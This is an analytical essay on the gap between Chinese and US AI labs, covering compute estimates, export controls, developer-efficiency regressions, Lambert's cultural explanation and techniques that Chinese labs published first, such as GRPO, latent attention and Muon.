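Compute may explain less of the Chinese lag than of progress at the frontier. The frontier result describes growth over less than two years, when a 5,000-fold increase in compute outweighed everything else. Rival labs' compute at any one date differs by much less, perhaps tenfold, and technique could make up a difference of that size. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, though mostly with small models.

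The estimates for the leading labs are too imprecise to show whose technique is better. Based on the published standard errors, DeepSeek's technique could be worth between 0.6 and 8 times the compute of a small developer, and OpenAI's between 0.2 and about 550 times.

The period effects give a rough estimate of how much more compute a lab needs if it learns about new techniques late. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. If that progress was steady, a lab that was seven months late with every shared technique would need about twice the compute to get the same result. The coefficients suggest that the progress came almost entirely in the first half of that period, and at that faster pace the lab would need nearly four times the compute. Both figures are smaller than the difference in compute between most Chinese labs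 and OpenAI.

The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, where technique has mattered most. When the researchers added the ten reasoning models they had data for, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. If that's right, DeepSeek matched o1's mathematics scores with a tenth of the training compute.

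### Why a developer effect doesn't measure staff

A large developer effect may reflect a talented team getting more out of each chip, but it also includes anything else the company does consistently, such as using better data or learning from a stronger model. Microsoft has one of the largest effects in the study, at about 60 times. It trained its Phi models partly on text written by larger models, and the formula does not count the compute that went into those models.

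The formula also leaves out experiments. Suppose two equally talented teams train models of the same size, but one can run 1,000 experiments beforehand and the other only 100. The first team will probably find a better training recipe. This advantage will appear in the regression as the team's secret sauce, even though it came from having more chips.

Most of the 809 models are versions of 211 base models, so the results attributed to a small team that fine-tuned Llama partly reflect Meta's work.

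The variation within companies is another reason for caution. Models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, even after the regression controlled for who made them and when. On a mathematics test, the ratio was 186. A company's staff surely don't change enough from one model to the next to explain such differences. Some models are built for a narrow purpose, and some experiments turn out badly.

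A better test would follow people who change labs and check whether efficiency rises at the lab they join or falls at the one they leave. The regression can't detect such changes because it gives each lab a single effect for the whole period.

### How large the compute gap is

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated how much power the buildings could use from satellite images of their cooling equipment, and inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's sales. They estimate that the three operating buildings hold about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A fourth building should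 open in December 2026, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects a total of 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, or 21 Horingers, at the end of 2025. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

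National estimates vary because some cover only the chips that Chinese companies own and others cover all the chips they can use. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which excludes smuggled chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts China's share of total capacity at 12% and the US share at 77%, a ratio of about six to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) finds a similar ratio when comparing the chips installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese firms.

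That access is now shrinking. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting American chips in data centers abroad. Rhodium Group expects the gap to widen to 12 times in 2027 as a result of strict enforcement, action against smuggling and an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200. By 2030 it could be 5 to 17 times, depending on how many chips China can make. Huawei now produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

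Chinese labs also have less money to spend on chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, compared two of the largest buyers in testimony to the House committee on China in April 2026. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

A lab can partly offset the shortage by choosing carefully how it uses its chips. Interconnected reports that some Chinese labs split their compute 3:1:1 among research, pre-training and post-training, so a lab with 10,000 chips would use 6,000 for research and 2,000 for each type of training. OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and the rest to serve customers. A lab with a tenth of OpenAI's chips and no customers would therefore have about a fifth as much compute for research and training as OpenAI.

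But most labs also have to serve customers. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that meeting demand used up most of his team's resources. The 3:1:1 split includes no share for serving customers, so it may describe only the chips that a lab sets aside for development.

### What a shortage of chips prevents

A shortage of chips hardly prevents a lab from reproducing older results. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million for V3, which covers about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. The Horinger site could supply that in about 35 hours if Huawei's chips worked together as smoothly as DeepSeek's Nvidia chips did. A model that needed 100 times as much would occupy the whole site for almost five months, and a lab would rarely have it to itself.

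For current frontier models, compute limits replication as well as invention. Epoch AI points out that even a follower who learned every secret on the day of a release would have to train a new model. If that took three months, the leader would have another three months to advance. A shortage of chips lengthens training or forces the follower to build a smaller model.

Inventing a technique takes many experiments, most of which fail. Some ideas also work only at large scale, as DeepSeek found with reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch AI adds that some inventions, including the Transformer (the architecture behind nearly all language models), save proportionally more compute in larger models, so they benefit rich labs most.

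Scarcity can also encourage invention. A lab with few chips has a strong reason to try a risky design that might save compute, while a lab planning a very large training run may prefer a design it already trusts. Epoch AI accepts this argument but doubts that the incentive outweighs the advantages of having more chips, because the labs with more chips also have excellent researchers and have produced most of the biggest inventions.

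Distillation helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it can cut the compute needed severalfold, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap without closing it. Chips are becoming harder to get and distillation harder to do, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* (November 2026). If the Chinese lag grows in 2027, it will therefore be hard to tell which restriction caused it.

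### The cultural account

After touring the Chinese labs, Nathan Lambert offered a different kind of explanation in Interconnects, arguing that their culture suits the work. He says their researchers bring a fresh perspective and are willing to do dull jobs, and that their smaller egos make large teams easier to run. He also points to the many people in China trained to solve problems that somebody has already shown to be solvable.

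He thinks American scientists do better if they speak up for their own work, and that the chance of becoming famous makes this self-promotion worse. Chinese researchers have no equivalent of the popular American podcasts that turn scientists into stars. He repeats a rumour that Meta's Llama organisation collapsed because too many people were pushing their own interests. He calls the cultural difference small but says it could meaningfully affect the models.

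A reader who replied to Lambert's essay blamed venture capital for much of the difference. Investors who expect one company to dominate the market will pay enormous sums for a well-known researcher, which gives researchers a reason to seek recognition. If that is the cause, the difference should fade as Chinese pay rises, and ByteDance's package for Guo Daya suggests that pay has begun to rise. Lambert also heard that Chinese researchers change labs often, much as American researchers do, which is hard to reconcile with unusual loyalty to the team.

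The account is weaker because at least one American lab, xAI in California, was also very good at following. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, the same year that DeepSeek started in Hangzhou. xAI's Grok 3 model joined the frontier group in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek's R1, so both companies took about two years to catch up.

They did so with very different resources. The think tank IFP describes an order for 1.3 million Nvidia chips as more than six times the size of xAI's first Colossus cluster, which implies that Colossus had about 200,000 chips. In 14 hours, that many chips would supply as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used to train V3. Epoch AI thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. xAI seems to have caught up largely by using far more compute. Its example shows that a lab can follow quickly without a Chinese work culture, but such a culture might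 still help a lab with few chips.

Meta had more compute than xAI and still fell behind. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier lab was using the equivalent of 996,000 H100s at the end of 2025, compared with xAI's 615,000, though Meta's figure could be as low as 606,000. Meta had also hired famous researchers at very high pay, and it could read DeepSeek's papers, as everyone could. The coefficients in Mertens and colleagues' regression on 61 large models from major developers imply that Meta needed about seven times as much compute as DeepSeek to reach the same score. Both companies publish the size of their models and training data, so this comparison is more reliable than any involving OpenAI, even with so few models.

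So a lab can have chips, highly paid staff and access to published methods and still do badly. Employing people with a Chinese background doesn't seem to be enough either, since half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence lab were reportedly from China. xAI has since fallen behind the top three as well, even though its owner has the world's largest AI data center and rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Poor organisation is an obvious possible explanation, and the rumour about Llama fits it, but a rumour about one company is weak evidence for a theory about two countries.

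The Allen Institute for AI relies on students, as the Chinese labs do, but has little compute. Its Olmo 3 model beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, according to Epoch AI, partly thanks to distillation. But Olmo 3 is a small model and far from the frontier.

A much simpler explanation is that any lab that is behind will look like a follower, because copying what works is the easiest way to catch up and the leader has nobody to copy. Many Chinese labs also started late. Lingua Sinica reports that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng began hiring language-model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular. Willison (2025) quotes Lambert as saying that some Chinese companies started working on large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed just six months to get close to the best open models. A newcomer's first models are bound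 to resemble existing ones, whatever its country. Lambert's account would also predict that Chinese labs would keep following even if they led in compute, but nobody can observe that yet.

### Methods that Chinese labs published first

The stronger claim, that Chinese labs can only follow, is easier to check because several methods now in wide use first appeared in their papers. As the table shows, all of these methods built on earlier US work.

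| Method | First published by | Date | Earlier work | Later users include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, or group-relative RL | DeepSeek | February 2024 | OpenAI's PPO algorithm | ByteDance |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek | May 2024 | Google's methods for shrinking attention's memory use | Moonshot |
| Muon in larger language models | Moonshot | February 2025 | Muon itself, by Keller Jordan and colleagues | Z.ai |
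| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek | September 2025 | OpenAI's sparse attention from 2019 | Z.ai |

Latent attention reduces the memory a language model needs to generate text. The model stores numbers for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them, and in a long text these can fill much of a chip's memory. Latent attention compresses them into a much smaller set. DeepSeek reported a 93% reduction compared with its previous model, which lets the same chips serve many more users at once.

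Sparse attention reduces the compute a model needs. Ordinary attention compares each token with every token before it, so a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 5 billion comparisons (100,000² ÷ 2). If each token uses only the 2,000 most relevant earlier ones, the number falls to about 200 million, or 25 times fewer. The model also has to find those 2,000 tokens, but it can do that with a calculation that takes much less compute. Chan notes that Z.ai has adopted DeepSeek's version, and that Moonshot has developed another method, which mixes ordinary attention with a "linear" kind that needs less compute.

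Muon is an optimiser, the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training text. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, and his colleagues introduced it in 2024 and tested it on small models. Moonshot worked out the changes needed for larger models and reported that Muon needed only about half the compute of the usual optimiser. Moonshot then used a modified version to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Making the method work on a model that size is original engineering, and other labs have adopted Moonshot's work.

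These examples disprove the claim that Chinese labs can only copy. The methods have probably spread further than they show, because the closed US labs can use these methods without disclosing it.

But no Chinese lab has yet released the best model overall, and none of the Chinese methods in the table changed what models could do as much as OpenAI's first reasoning model did. Epoch AI credits the most important inventions, including modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, to OpenAI and Google. The Chinese methods mostly get more out of limited chips or memory, and Chinese labs are short of both, which suggests that the shortage affects what they invent as well as how much.

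Good methods can't put a lab ahead of richer rivals that also adopt them. Suppose a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute finds a way to halve the compute needed for training. The effective gap falls from tenfold to fivefold, but returns to tenfold once the lab publishes the method and the rival uses it. The absence of a Chinese model at the frontier is therefore weak evidence that Chinese researchers lack original ideas.

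In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the real gap between China and the United States was between originality and imitation, and that China would always be a follower unless this changed. But IFP, which wants tighter export controls, also quotes him as saying that money had "never been the problem" for DeepSeek and that the problem was bans on advanced chips.

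At the Beijing conference in January 2026, one lab leader said that Chinese researchers were experts at getting the most out of a few chips but lacked "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm", according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Labs that want to buy more chips have a reason to complain about them, but no similar reason to admit to excessive caution. The admission therefore deserves more weight, though it is still one person's opinion.

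The two complaints may also have the same cause. A lab that can afford only one large run a year has good reason to keep risky ideas out of it, even if its researchers are bold. Tang Jie of Z.ai, who has said that the gap with the United States may be widening, puts his hopes in researchers born in the 1990s and 2000s. He told the conference that they could concentrate on breakthroughs if China's environment for innovation improved and labs were under less pressure to keep delivering products. Z.ai now has public shareholders, who are likely to add to that pressure.
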